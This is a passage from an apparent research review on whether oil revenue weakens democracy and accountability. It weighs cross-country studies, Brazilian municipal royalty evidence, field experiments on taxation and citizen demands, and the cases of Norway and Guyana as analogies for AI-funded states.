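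They found little evidence that resource income systematically prevented democratisation, and in some countries it contributed to it. They also found that the quality of a country's institutions did not by itself determine the result, which conflicts with Cassidy's finding that the harm was concentrated where institutions were weak. The embargo is an imperfect test because it also affected the comparison countries. Many of them had to pay far more for imported fuel, and the resulting economic trouble may have changed their politics too.

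Brückner, Ciccone and Tesei (2012), in *Oil Price Shocks, Income, and Democracy*, used every change in the oil price from 1960 to 2007. For each country, they multiplied the price change by net oil exports as a share of GDP, so the same rise counted as a large gain for Kuwait, a small gain for a minor exporter and a loss for an importer. They included fixed effects for countries and years.

Countries became more democratic when a change in the oil price made them richer. If net oil exports are 10% of GDP, a 10% rise in the oil price raises growth in GDP per head by about 1 percentage point. An extra percentage point of growth from oil prices raised a country's Polity score by about 0.2% of the score's full range at first, and by about 2% in the long run. It also raised an autocracy's chance of becoming a democracy by about 0.4 percentage points, compared with an average chance of about 3%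 a year in the data.

The long-run figure is less certain than the immediate one. Brückner and colleagues calculated it from how slowly democracy scores adjust, which implies a final effect about ten times the initial one. When they directly measured the effect of a price change after ten years, it was only about three times the initial effect.

Still, their result held in several tests. They found the effect even when they left out countries that produce or consume more than 1% of the world's oil, where events could move the price. When they looked only at 44 net exporters, the estimate was larger but less precise. The estimate was also almost the same before and after 1987, although price rises should have become more harmful in the later period if oil had begun to block democracy around 1980, as Andersen and Ross argue.

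Brückner and colleagues think that rises in oil prices help democracy by making people richer, which fits the theory that richer societies demand more political participation. They found no separate effect of oil prices once they allowed for economic growth, though those estimates were imprecise. But other research based on changes in resource prices, cited by Cassidy, found that windfalls made autocracies more autocratic and had no effect in democracies.

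### When production falls

If oil money keeps autocrats in power, losing it should weaken them. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, tested this on 36 countries whose production per head peaked between 1960 and 2019. Each had produced at least two barrels per head a year on average, with production growing for at least five years before the peak and falling for at least ten years after it. A government can know roughly how much oil it has, but the exact year of the peak is hard to predict or choose because it depends on many separate fields.

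Andersen and colleagues measured democracy by the V-Dem polyarchy index, which rates elections, voting rights and the freedoms of expression and association from 0 to 1. The following figures treat this as a scale from 0 to 100. They followed each country from ten years before its peak to twenty years after it, and modelled its score as

democracy score = country's baseline + average for the year + effect of the time since the peak.

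In the ten years before the peak, the estimated effect never strayed more than half a point from zero. Afterwards it rose steadily.

| Years after the peak | Gain in points, relative to the trend among the 36 countries | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0 to 3 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 1 to 10 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 1 to 14 |
| 15 | 8.7 | 3 to 15 |
| 20 | 9.8 | 3 to 16 |

After Andersen and colleagues removed each country's baseline and the common trend, 33 of the 36 countries had higher scores ten years after the peak. Not all of these increases were transitions to democracy. The countries with the largest gains include Angola, Oman and the Republic of Congo, which all remained autocracies, and the United States, which was a democracy throughout.

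The gain after 15 years was about 13 points in the 22 countries that peaked after 1980. In the 14 that peaked earlier, it was about 8 points and not statistically significant. Andersen and colleagues attribute the difference to the nationalisations of the 1970s, after which governments lost much more revenue when production fell. But prices may also explain it. At least seven of those 14 countries, including Libya, Saudi Arabia and Iraq, peaked between 1970 and 1979, when the price of oil was soaring, so their rulers could sell fewer barrels at several times the old price and not be short of money.

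Large producers seemed to change the most. Among countries whose production peaked after 1980, those with more than 20 barrels per head gained about 20 points after 15 years, compared with about 14 for the rest. That would fit the theory, but there were only six large producers, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### What happened to revenue, protest and repression

Andersen and colleagues also checked whether rulers lost money. In the 27 countries with data, total government revenue began to fall a year after the peak, and ten years after the peak it was lower by about 10% of GDP. This result was borderline statistically significant. Protests for democracy and competition in elections increased over the first six or seven years. Government violence such as torture and killings did not change for about a decade and then fell sharply, so rulers did not respond to the protests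 with a general crackdown.

This sequence is consistent with the revenue claim but does not show which part of the claim explains it. Citizens may have demanded more because the government taxed them more heavily, or because it cut subsidies and public jobs. Andersen and colleagues cannot separate these explanations because they measured total revenue, not the taxes people paid. Their evidence on repression is slightly more informative. State violence declined several years after protest grew, whereas one might expect it to decline first if autocrats had fallen simply because they could no longer pay their police.

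Andersen and colleagues find another limit when they compare the 22 later producers with countries that have no oil. Before the peak, the producers fell steadily further behind. Afterwards they stopped falling behind, apparently because oil production was declining, but they did not catch up. In their introduction, Andersen and colleagues write that these producers converged towards the rest of the world, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports.

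Other events could have caused both the political change and the timing of the peak. Andersen and colleagues found 13 countries where an important event happened at about the same time as the peak, including Mexico's economic crisis of 1982, Nigeria's coup of 1975 and the Arab Spring in Egypt. Their main result held when they removed all 13, which left 23 countries. It also held when they removed any single country, or the nine with the highest and lowest average scores.

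These checks do not cover events that came some years after a peak. Hungary, which had one of the largest gains, became a democracy as Soviet control of eastern Europe ended. Albania and Romania are also in the sample, and none of the three is among the 13 that Andersen and colleagues removed. The average for each year does not solve this problem, because the end of Soviet control transformed eastern Europe far more than the Gulf. In Iran, production per head peaked in 1973, but the revolution of 1979 disrupted the oil industry and replaced the government, so politics helped cause the long decline that put the country in the sample.

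Rulers who run short of money do not always give way to voters. Syria and Yemen, two of the 36 countries, later had civil wars. An average gain of 9 points can include a few collapses among many modest improvements.

The Center for Global Development issued the study as a working paper in June 2022 and still listed it as one in April 2026, with the same figures. The evidence is therefore promising but preliminary. It also comes from falling oil production, which may have no equivalent in AI, since AI does not run out as an oil field does.

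### Why the results conflict

Masi and Ricciuti found that autocracies did worse after a peak, while Andersen and colleagues found that they did better. The main reason is probably that Masi and Ricciuti studied peaks in discoveries and Andersen and colleagues studied peaks in production. Production can rise for years after a country's largest discoveries, as it develops the fields. Discoveries in the Republic of Congo peaked in 1984 and its production per head peaked in 1998. In Mexico the years were 1977 and 1982. Oil production was therefore growing for much of the period that Masi and Ricciuti studied. This means their results for autocracies support the political resource curse, even if their own explanation, that rulers tighten control as oil becomes scarcer, is wrong.

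The Republic of Congo's result also depends heavily on the measure. Andersen and colleagues list it among the largest gainers after its production peaked. In Masi and Ricciuti's Polity data, its average score barely rose, from −4.6 in 2000 to 2004 to −4 over the following years. The two indices rate different things, and Andersen and colleagues report a gain relative to other oil producers.

The conflict with Brückner and colleagues is harder to resolve. Falling prices and falling production both reduce a ruler's oil income, yet Brückner and colleagues' results imply that a fall in the price makes an exporter less democratic, while Andersen and colleagues find that falling production makes it more democratic. One possible explanation is that rulers expect prices to recover and can borrow or use savings until they do, whereas an exhausted field will not refill. But Brückner and colleagues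 show that price changes have tended to last, and a ruler who borrowed through the long slump after 1985 would eventually have run out of credit.

A rise in the oil price can also increase private incomes along with government revenue, and people with more money of their own may be better able to demand a say in government. If so, the rise strengthens both the ruler and the citizens, and which effect is larger may depend on how much of the money the state keeps. That would be consistent with the stronger results after nationalisation in Andersen and colleagues' study, but not with Brückner and colleagues' finding that price rises had almost the same effect before and after 1987.

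The discovery and geology studies agree more closely. Tsui and Cassidy used different sources of variation, and both found that oil harms democracy mainly where rulers already faced few limits. Masi and Ricciuti's more convincing country results, such as Cameroon's, fit this pattern. Cassidy's result weakens the argument that reverse causation explains the whole relationship, because rulers cannot choose their geology. But the pattern may not hold everywhere, because Liou and Musgrave found that some countries became more democratic after a sudden gain in oil income, and good institutions did not reliably predict which ones.

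None of these studies gives separate results for young or fragile democracies that came to depend on oil for most of their revenue. Wiens and colleagues' data have much the same gap.

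## A natural experiment with oil royalties in Brazilian towns

Brazil's coastal towns provide some of the evidence on elected governments that the country studies lack. Every mayor has to win elections, and local institutions range from strong to weak. A national law, not the mayor, determines how much oil money each town receives, so Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026) treat the income as a natural experiment in their draft paper, *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*. They ask whether the money helps mayors keep their jobs, and whether this depends on how strong local institutions were before the money arrived.

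### How the law divides the money

The state-controlled oil company, Petrobras, pays royalties of close to 10% of the value of the oil it produces. A 1997 law sets out how governments share them. Suppose the fields off one state produce oil worth 1,000 million reais in a year, which yields royalties of 100 million. Municipalities receive 30% of the first 50 million, or 15 million. Most of this goes to the towns nearest the fields, and smaller shares go to neighboring towns and towns with pipelines. Each town's share also depends on its population. Municipalities receive 22.5% of the other 50 million, or 11.25 million. This part goes to the towns that face the fields, as determined by lines drawn out to sea from the coast. A town that faces 40% of the fields gets 4.5 million of it.

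A town's oil royalties depend on its position on the coast, the world oil price and how much Petrobras pumps, none of which a mayor controls. Brazil's oil output more than doubled between 1996 and 2012, and royalties to the median town tripled after adjusting for inflation.

Oil on land can also bring a town workers and contracts, which might help the mayor even without royalties. Offshore wells are hundreds of miles out and depend on a single port, so they affect most towns only through the municipal budget. Bhavnani and colleagues therefore calculated how much each town should receive from offshore oil under the formula, and used only the part of its actual royalties that this calculation predicts.

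A town can have some influence over the royalties it gets under the formula, by attracting a pipeline or growing faster than its neighbours. Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, therefore based their study of Brazilian towns on oil output instead of royalties. The problem is probably small in the later study, because very few towns changed category and the estimates include fixed effects for each town. Bhavnani and colleagues also found that the royalties a town would receive in the next term did not predict whether its mayor won re-election in this one. If popular mayors had been attracting royalties, the two would probably have been related.

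### Re-election where institutions are weak and strong

The study covers 939 municipalities and the four local elections from 2000 to 2012. It stops in 2012 because a 2013 law required towns to spend their royalties on education and health, which took away the mayors' discretion.

Bhavnani and colleagues expect oil money to help a mayor only if the local council, courts and auditors are too weak to stop him from using it for his own re-election. They measure the strength of institutions by the taxes a town collected in 2000, as a share of its GDP. Their main estimate is

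change in the chance of re-election = (0.0198 − 0.0089 × ln T) × change in ln R,

where T is the tax share in per cent, R is the town's royalties and ln is the natural logarithm. The table uses this equation, and similar ones for the other outcomes, to show what happens when royalties rise tenfold. The two towns are one standard deviation below and above the average on the logarithmic tax measure.

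| Outcome | Town that collects 1.8% of GDP in taxes | Town that collects 9% | Is the difference between the towns statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the mayor wins re-election | +3.4 points | +0.1 points | Yes |
| Administrative spending per head | +10% | +0.5% | Yes |
| Public employees per 1,000 residents | +1.5 | +0.5 | Only weakly |
| Campaign spending by the mayor's party | +15% | +7% | No |
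| Turnout | +0.5 points | −0.3 points | Yes |

Mayors won re-election in about 30% of all elections, including those in which term limits barred them from running. Royalties had a statistically significant effect on re-election in towns that collected less than about 4% of GDP in taxes, roughly 60% of the sample.

The draft's larger figure for the weaker town, 6.5 points, is for a rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of royalties, or about 78 times as much money. Such a rise is possible because many towns received very little. The average logarithm corresponds to only about 6,700 reais a year, although towns with no royalties in a given term pull it down. Most of these mayors were therefore far from dependent on oil money.

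### How firm is the difference?

The evidence that royalties help mayors on average is stronger than the evidence that institutions change the effect. When Bhavnani and colleagues measured royalties per inhabitant, the difference between towns with weak and strong institutions was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. The same happened when they used GDP per head instead of taxes to measure institutions.

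Tax collection is also an indirect measure of whether anyone can restrain a mayor. Bhavnani and colleagues show that towns with higher taxes were more likely to have citizens' councils that oversee schools, policing and planning, and complied better with a transparency law. But taxes explain only 2% to 6% of the variation in whether a town has each type of council. When the researchers counted the councils directly, royalties again helped mayors less where oversight was stronger, but the result was only weakly significant and covered two elections.

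Chance determined which towns faced an oil field but not which had strong institutions, so high-tax towns may also have richer or better-informed voters. The result held when Bhavnani and colleagues allowed towns with different literacy, poverty and population to follow different trends, but they did not test whether these characteristics, rather than institutions, made royalties less useful to a mayor. People who pay more local tax may also watch the mayor more closely, which would fit the tax channel but would not require strong councils or courts.

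### How mayors used the money

The pattern in the table fits patronage. Mayors in low-tax towns spent more on salaries and running costs and employed more people, who could then campaign for them and bring voters to the polls. The evidence on campaign spending is too imprecise to add much.

Royalties did not detectably raise spending on health or education in either kind of town, nor did they reduce the number of candidates or parties. Patronage is therefore a more likely explanation for the extra votes than better services or weaker competition, though the study cannot show that the extra jobs caused those votes.

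A national survey gives weaker support. Among 885 respondents, those in low-tax towns with higher royalties were more likely to say that someone had offered them something for their vote. But the same analysis implies that half a standard deviation more royalties raised self-reported turnout in low-tax towns by 36 percentage points. In the official results, a full standard deviation raised turnout by only 1.5 points, even in the towns with the lowest taxes. The survey's turnout estimate is too large to be believable, which casts doubt on its vote-buying estimate too.

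### Money that did not reach residents

Caselli and Michaels traced what happened to the money by comparing 31 coastal areas that had only offshore oil with 156 that had none. For every extra real of oil revenue, local governments reported spending 82 centavos (hundredths of a real), including 18 on housing and urban development, 14 on education and culture, 13 on transport and 11 on health and sanitation.

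Residents saw little of the oil money. Caselli and Michaels found no clear improvement in roads, water supply or sewerage. An extra million reais in 2000 was associated with about three more teachers and two more classrooms five years later, but this association disappeared when they looked at changes over time. The incomes of the poorest fifth of households rose by about 9 centavos for each real of oil revenue. If the government had shared out the money equally, those incomes would have risen by one real for each real of revenue.

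The estimate for average household income is less informative. It is close to zero, but its margin of error includes a gain of about 90 centavos per real. Excluding the two areas with the most oil per head leaves the study's estimates similar but makes them far less precise.

Caselli and Michaels suspect, on evidence they call circumstantial, that mayors and their associates stole some of the money and used some of it to win votes. In their 2009 working paper, they found more allegations of illegal activity by mayors where oil output was very large. In Campos dos Goytacazes, the largest producer, senior officials were accused in 2008 of diverting the equivalent of $140 million. Voters there may not have known how much the town received. In a 2004 survey, 66% of respondents underestimated its monthly oil income.

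Reported spending on education and health rose in one study but not in the other, perhaps partly because they measure oil money differently. Caselli and Michaels give each real of revenue equal weight, so the few towns with enormous revenues dominate their results. Bhavnani and colleagues use logarithms, which treat a rise from 1,000 to 10,000 reais like a rise from 1 million to 10 million, even though the smaller rise would not pay for many classrooms.

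### Corruption and the quality of candidates

Other income that mayors do not have to raise locally seems to have similar effects. Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2013), in an article also called *The Political Resource Curse*, studied federal transfers, which jump when a town's population passes certain thresholds. A town with 10,200 people is entitled to more money than a town in the same state with 10,100, although the two are otherwise much alike. The researchers measured corruption using reports by federal auditors, who choose towns by lottery.

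In the June 2012 version of the study, Brollo and colleagues estimate that 10% more in transfers had these effects:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Towns with any corruption, broadly defined | +4.7 points |
| Towns with severe violations | +7.3 points |
| Opponents with a college degree | −2.7 points |
| The mayor's chance of re-election | +4 points |

They argue that theft is harder to notice in a larger budget. If a mayor takes 10 from a budget of 100, services fall by 10%. If he takes 10 from 200, they fall by 5%, and voters may blame mediocre management. They found that voters punished exposed corruption less just above the thresholds. In their theory, the chance to steal also attracts less able candidates, and a mayor who faces weaker opponents can steal more and still win.

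A 10% rise in transfers helped mayors more than a tenfold rise in royalties because it was more money. The average transfer in the main sample was about 3.4 million reais a year, so a 10% rise adds about 340,000 reais. A tenfold rise in royalties from 6,700 reais adds only about 60,000.

The exact estimates are uncertain. Bocconi University reported that an earlier draft put the rise in corruption at 17% on the broad definition and 24% on the narrow one. The 2012 version put it at about 6% and 16%. The figures in Bhavnani and colleagues' draft could also change.

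Research on oil money supports the finding about corruption more clearly than the finding about candidates. In *The Effects of Oil Windfalls on Political Corruption*, Baragwanath estimates that a one-standard-deviation rise in royalties increased corruption by 29%. She also found that towns with royalties moved spending away from activities that federal auditors watch closely. But Bhavnani and colleagues found no effect of royalties on the education or profession of the mayor's strongest challenger. Katovich found that less-educated candidates entered local politics after companies announced oil discoveries, so the expectation of money may matter more than its arrival.

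### Do voters catch up?

Oil royalties may help a mayor only until voters learn how much money the town receives. Monteiro and Ferraz (2010), in *Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?*, studied the same boom and found that mayors had a large advantage in the election that followed it. Voters first took the new public jobs as a sign of ability. But services did not improve, and when voters later knew more about the royalties, they voted the mayors out. Monteiro and Ferraz conclude that oil did not make leaders unaccountable, because elections and the media eventually corrected the problem.

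Bhavnani and colleagues' data partly support this. The average effect of royalties on re-election shrank with each election and, at the estimated rate, would have disappeared by about the fourth. They found no clear sign that the difference between weak and strong towns also shrank, but dividing the data this finely leaves wide margins of error. Voters do seem to have reacted to disappointment. Katovich found that mayors were less likely to win re-election when oil revenue was lower than people had expected.

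### From mayors to national rulers

The Brazilian evidence shows cause more reliably than the country comparisons do, because the towns share a national political system and have almost no control over the oil. It also agrees with the country-level finding that oil does most harm where rulers already face few limits. But a mayor who wins a second term through patronage has not ended democracy, because opponents can still run and he can serve only two terms in a row. Brazilian mayors also lose unusually often, so a higher re-election rate would not be bad in itself.

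The towns are in a democracy where federal courts, police and auditors can act against a mayor, and where the national government eventually took away mayors' control over the royalties. A president who receives oil money has no higher government to answer to. Oil money could therefore have a larger effect on a national government with weak institutions, although the national press and opposition probably watch a president more closely than anyone watches a small-town mayor. Guyana is closer to this case because its national government receives the oil money.

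These results support a conditional version of the revenue claim, since the effect of the money seems to depend on local institutions. They support the spending channel more than the tax channel. Brollo and colleagues report that local taxes provided only 6% of revenue in towns with fewer than 50,000 people, so mayors hardly depended on local taxpayers even before the boom. Caselli and Michaels found no sign that oil money led towns to cut those taxes.

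The claim about labour remains untested because offshore oil did not replace residents' work. Mayors who received more royalties hired more people because they still needed residents to win elections.

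## Experiments on whether paying taxes makes citizens demand more

The evidence from Brazilian towns cannot test the tax channel because their mayors raised too little tax. That channel depends on the claim that people who pay taxes watch their government more closely, and object more when it wastes money, than people whose government is funded by windfalls. Writers on AI, including Kulveit and colleagues, rely on the same claim when they predict that citizens who stop funding the state will take less part in politics.

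It is hard to tell from history whether paying taxes makes citizens demand more. *Building State and Citizen*, a draft of Jonathan Weigel's study of taxation in the Democratic Republic of Congo, points out that elites may have extended the vote to justify taxes they already wanted to raise, so representation may have led to taxation. People who face a new tax might also leave the complaining to others, or move somewhere the state cannot tax them, instead of demanding more from the government. Researchers have therefore run experiments that randomize who pays a tax or hears about one.

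### A simulated tax in Indonesia

*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) reports an experiment with 1,863 adults in Blora, a poor farming district in Java. Blora got most of its budget from the central government and expected large revenues from an oil and gas field. Paler's dissertation, *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (2012), contains an earlier version of the study with the full procedure and results.

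Canvassers visited people at home in the months before a local election in 2010. Each participant earned about half a day's farm wage and divided it among household expenses, an exercise meant to make the money feel like their own. The tax group earned 14,000 rupiah, about $1.40. The canvasser took 4,000 of this as a simulated tax and added 6,000 from another source to make 10,000, which represented the district's budget. The windfall group earned 10,000 and kept all of it, so both groups ended up with the same amount. They watched the canvasser assemble the same budget mainly from central transfers and natural resource revenue.

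Half of each group also learned how the district spent its money. People had guessed that about 55% went to services and programmes for citizens, but the true figure was about 30%.

At the end, each participant received a postcard on which they could say they were satisfied with the district government or ask it to do better. To return it, they had to walk to a mailbox, on average about ten minutes away. Paler measured criticism as the share of people who returned a critical card minus the share who returned a satisfied one.

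| Outcome | Windfall group | Tax group | Is the difference statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interested in learning how the district spends its budget | 76% | 81% | Yes |
| Interested in learning what the government is doing | 76% | 79% | Only weakly |
| Agrees that they should pay more attention to the government | 91% | 90% | No |
| Returned the postcard | 79% | 78% | No |
| Net criticism, among people without the spending information | 71% | 77% | Yes |
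| Net criticism, among people with the spending information | 78% | 75% | No |

The tax increased expressed interest in the budget by 5 percentage points, about half the gap between people who had completed primary school and people who had not. But expressing interest takes no effort, and the tax did not lead more people to walk to the mailbox. It did make the cards more critical, but only among people who had not learned how the district spent its money.

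The spending information had a much larger effect on opinion than the tax did. The share of people who thought their leaders were doing a worse job than expected rose by 43 percentage points in the windfall group and 45 in the tax group, so people were about equally displeased by the waste whether or not they had just paid towards the budget. If this holds elsewhere, publishing the accounts of a government that lives on rents could still anger its citizens.

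Loomas and colleagues later reran the data and code from Paler's published article and reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked. This makes a calculation error less likely, but it does not show that a new experiment would get the same results.

### Oil, aid and tax money in Ghana and Uganda

A larger study found no difference between taxes and windfalls. *On Revenues and Accountability* (de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments with about 3,600 people in Ghana and 3,200 in Uganda. Interviewers randomly assigned people to four groups. They told three of the groups that the government would receive a large sum over the next few years, at least 2.1 billion cedis in Ghana or 5 trillion shillings in Uganda. One group heard that the money would come from taxes, another from newly discovered oil and the third from foreign aid. The fourth group heard about aid that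 would go to non-governmental organisations (NGOs) instead of the government.

Participants could then sign a petition for an independent agency to track the money, offer to text their member of parliament, and donate part of their interview payment to groups that monitor the government. In an *Erratum* that left their conclusions unchanged, de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2019) report that 61% of the Ghanaians and about 58% of the Ugandans signed the petition, either anonymously or by name. About half of the participants in each country donated.

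But people who heard about taxes were no more likely to act than people who heard about oil or aid. The estimated differences were small and the margins of error narrow, so the study probably did not miss a large effect. People also did not expect politicians to steal less of the tax money or spend more of it on public services. The result was the same among people who paid income tax. Who would handle the money mattered more than where it came from. People expected more benefit from aid that went to NGOs and were more willing to act on it, especially in Uganda.

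Only about 70% of participants later remembered where the money was supposed to come from, and those who had heard about taxes forgot more often. The main results leave out everyone who forgot, which weakens them because the groups being compared are no longer purely random. Leaving these people out probably did not hide an effect, because those who remembered the word "taxes" should have been the ones who cared about it most.

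*Foreign aid, oil revenues, and political accountability* reports six experiments in the same two countries and also finds no difference between aid and oil. It does not compare either with taxes, so it supports only part of the broader result.

### A real tax in Congo

The experiment in Indonesia simulated a tax, and those in Ghana and Uganda only mentioned one in a sentence during an interview. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) studied a real tax in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The government sent collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods, out of the city's 356, to register properties and ask for property tax. For most residents, this was the first time the state had registered them or asked them for a formal tax.

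In the taxed neighbourhoods, 11.6% of owners paid, compared with 0.1% in the others. Residents of taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting held by the government or submit an evaluation of its work. Weigel reports this as a 31% increase, which implies that about 16% took part where there was no campaign.

Weigel estimates that taking part cost the average citizen about a day's household income, and that people in taxed neighbourhoods spent 43% more on it than people elsewhere. This makes the Kananga study the strongest evidence that taxation leads people to act on their opinions of the government, not just express them.

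The collector's visit probably affected people who refused to pay as well as those who paid. Payment rose by 11.5 percentage points and participation by 5, so if only those who paid had changed their behaviour, more than four in ten of them would have had to start participating. Residents of taxed neighbourhoods came to believe that the provincial government had more revenue, lost less of it to leakage and had a greater responsibility to provide public goods.

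This makes the result harder to apply to oil. If people took part because they thought the government now had money worth asking for, news of an oil discovery might have had the same effect. The experiment compared taxed people with untaxed people, and neither group learned that the government had received a windfall.

The demand for a voice may also fade as people get used to being taxed. A summary from ICTD, a research centre on taxation in developing countries, notes that a first tax campaign changes the relationship between citizens and the state in a way that later campaigns may not. Someone who has paid tax for thirty years may react differently to a tax, or to its abolition, than someone who has just received a first bill.

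### Loss and ownership

The political scientist Lucy Martin proposes that loss aversion leads taxed citizens to punish bad leaders. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a missed gain of the same size. Suppose that a loss feels twice as bad, and that a leader pockets 4 from a public fund. The citizen has missed a gain of 4 if the fund came from oil, but has suffered a loss that feels like 8 if it came from taxes on her wages. If the burden of punishing the leader feels like 6, she will do it only when the fund came from her taxes.

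Martin used laboratory games in Uganda to test whether paying taxes makes citizens demand more. *Taxation and Government Accountability in Uganda*, a summary by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), describes how one player, the leader, allocated a group fund, and another, the citizen, could pay to punish the leader. The 371 participants came from low-income neighbourhoods of Kampala. They played each game only once, so a citizen could not hope that punishing the leader would improve the leader's behaviour next time.

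In an experimental game in Uganda, taxation raised citizens' willingness to punish by 12% overall, and by 30% among those with the most experience of paying taxes. This suggests that the effect does not simply wear off with experience. But past tax payment was not randomly assigned, and people who pay more tax also differ from others in their work and income.

The evidence from Indonesia does not support loss aversion. Paler offered participants a choice between a certain payment and a gamble that could win them 4,000 rupiah, the amount the tax group had just given up. If the tax group felt the tax as a loss, they should have been more willing to gamble to recover it, but they valued the gamble the same as the windfall group did. They were also no angrier with the government. They were slightly more likely to say that the money in the budget belonged to citizens (80% compared with 77%) and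 that the budget was relevant to their daily lives (89% compared with 84%).

de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues develop the idea that ownership is what matters. In laboratory experiments in Uganda and Ghana and a nationally representative experiment in Uganda, *Owning It* finds that people demand more of their government when they feel more strongly that public money is theirs. The two explanations can overlap. As *Accountability and taxation*, a later study, points out, people who feel that public revenue is theirs may experience its misuse as a loss.

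If a sense of ownership makes citizens demand more, taxation is only one way to create it. *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes*, the published version of the study in Ghana and Uganda, gives two explanations for its result. One is that people may feel that oil belongs to the nation and object to its theft as much as to the theft of their taxes. The other is that most people there pay value-added tax, which is included in the price of what they buy, so they may not notice how much they contribute.

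### Why the experiments disagree

In Indonesia, the tax raised interest in the budget but not the number of postcards, which fits the idea that taxation changes what people say but not what they are willing to do when it takes effort or money. The results from the other countries don't fit that idea. In Congo, people gave up time and money, and in Ghana and Uganda, the source of the revenue affected neither opinions nor donations.

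Whether people faced a demand for money better explains the results. Taxation had its clearest effects in Kananga, where collectors came to the door, and in Martin's games, where players lost income they had earned. It had no detectable effect where interviewers only mentioned taxes that everyone would pay. Paler's experiment falls between these cases because people handed over cash they had received minutes earlier, so they lost nothing overall. Almost all of them, including those in the windfall group, also came from households that had paid some tax in the previous year, so the experiment changed how they thought about the district's money for an afternoon but not whether they were taxpayers.

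The studies also examined different decisions. Residents of Kananga were deciding whether to engage with a government that had just begun to tax them, while Ghanaians were deciding whether to monitor a fixed sum that the government would receive in any case. A visible personal tax could quite possibly make people more demanding even if they care just as much about stolen oil money as about stolen tax money.

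The tax channel therefore depends on the kind of tax. A government that used oil money to abolish a visible tax on homes or wages might face slightly fewer demands from its citizens. Replacing taxes hidden in prices would have less effect, because those taxes prompt fewer demands to begin with.

### What citizens demand and what rulers need

The revenue claim combines two mechanisms. Citizens may demand more because they pay taxes, or rulers may concede more because they need the revenue. These experiments test only the first. The second can operate regardless of how taxpayers feel about public money. In the theory of Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien, which de la Cuesta and colleagues discuss, a government that wants revenue defers to the people whose assets it hopes to tax, especially if they can move those assets out of its reach.

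Suppose, with invented numbers, that taxpayers can withhold 30 in taxes from a ruler by hiding income or leaving the country. They want an elected council, which would leave him with 20 less to spend as he likes. He accepts the council because refusing would cost him 30. Now suppose oil lets him cut taxes so far that they could withhold only 5. He now does better by refusing, even if they want the council just as much. If they also sign just as many petitions, a researcher who counts petitions will see no difference between the two situations.

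None of these experiments tested what a government concedes when it depends more on taxpayers. The simulated tax in Indonesia did not change the district's income, and Paler acknowledges that it gave citizens no real extra leverage. People in the tax group thought that 38% of the district's revenue came from taxes, compared with 10% in the windfall group, but they were no more likely to believe that citizens had power over the government. In Kananga the government did collect more money, but Weigel's main results concern what residents did, not what officials gave them in return.

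The closest evidence about politicians comes from a study in which de la Cuesta and colleagues gave the same statements about future revenue to about 500 current and former members of parliament in Ghana and Uganda. The politicians did not expect to have more control over tax money than over oil money or aid paid to the government, or expect tax money to do the public more good. This counts slightly against the idea that politicians treat tax money with special care. But the statements described money that the government was already going to receive, so the politicians did not have to consider what they would offer taxpayers to get it.

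Andersen, Hamang and Ross's study of declining oil production comes closer to testing the effect of rulers' need for their citizens. But protests increased as revenue fell, so both rulers' need and citizens' demands may have contributed.

The argument about AI depends mainly on what rulers need, since Drago and Laine expect rulers to neglect citizens whether or not they complain. If the result from Ghana and Uganda holds more widely, citizens of a state funded by AI might object to waste as much as taxpayers do. That would weaken the prediction that citizens would become passive, but it would not give an autocrat a reason to listen to them. An elected government would still have a reason to listen, because people can vote it out whether or not they pay taxes.

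## Country cases: Norway, Guyana, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway is the best-known example of an elected government that stayed accountable to its voters after it became rich from oil. Drillers found its first large field, Ekofisk, in 1969, when the country had been an independent democracy for more than sixty years. The Intelligence Curse quotes Steinar Holden, an economist who advised the Norwegian finance ministry, as saying that Norway also already had competent officials who were rarely corrupt, courts that worked well, and a press that monitored the system's performance.

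### Norway's fund, and what one success can show

Norway saves much of its oil income in a state investment fund. Parliament created the fund by law in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. Since 2001, governments have followed a rule that limits spending from the fund, over time, to its expected return after inflation. They estimated that return at 4% a year until 2017 and have estimated it at 3% since. Drago and Laine value the fund at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian, so the rule allows spending of about $9,000 per person a year.

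Norway's oil fund cannot be the reason the country's democracy survived the first decades of oil, because it held no money until 27 years after the discovery of the Ekofisk field. The spending rule is only a guideline, which a parliamentary majority could drop. It has lasted because parties and voters have wanted to keep it. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll 2026), a study of Guyana, points out that the politicians whom such funds are meant to restrain also write the laws governing the funds. It quotes an earlier verdict that oil funds "may work only when they are not needed".

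Norway's democracy has survived oil, which disproves the claim that oil always destroys democracy, but few scholars believe that. Its survival is much weaker evidence about how dangerous oil is. If oil gave an established democracy a 30% chance of breaking down within fifty years, Norway's would still have had a 70% chance of surviving. If oil were harmless and the chance of breakdown were only 2%, the chance of survival would have been 98%, which is only 1.4 times as high.

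We also cannot tell from Norway alone which of its advantages mattered, because it had all of them at once. Botswana provides a little evidence that a country may not need them all. It was already a democracy when it found large diamond deposits in 1967, and it too avoided democratic decline, even though its democracy was rated well below Norway's. But studies of minerals other than oil and gas find weaker political effects or none, so Botswana may have faced a smaller danger.

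Another problem with using Norway to test the revenue claim is that its government has always needed its taxpayers. The Intelligence Curse lists Norway among the rentier states but puts oil's share of state revenue at only about 30%. Much of the rest comes from taxes on what Norwegians earn and buy. Norway is a democracy with a large extra income, so its case can't show what happens when a government stops needing taxpayers.

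### Guyana: a case where the curse should appear

Guyana had a much weaker democracy when it found oil than Norway did, and the money arrived much faster. Swenson and Schmoll chose Guyana as a "most-likely case", one where a theory's predictions should hold if they hold anywhere. If the political resource curse explains little even there, it probably explains less in general than its supporters believe.

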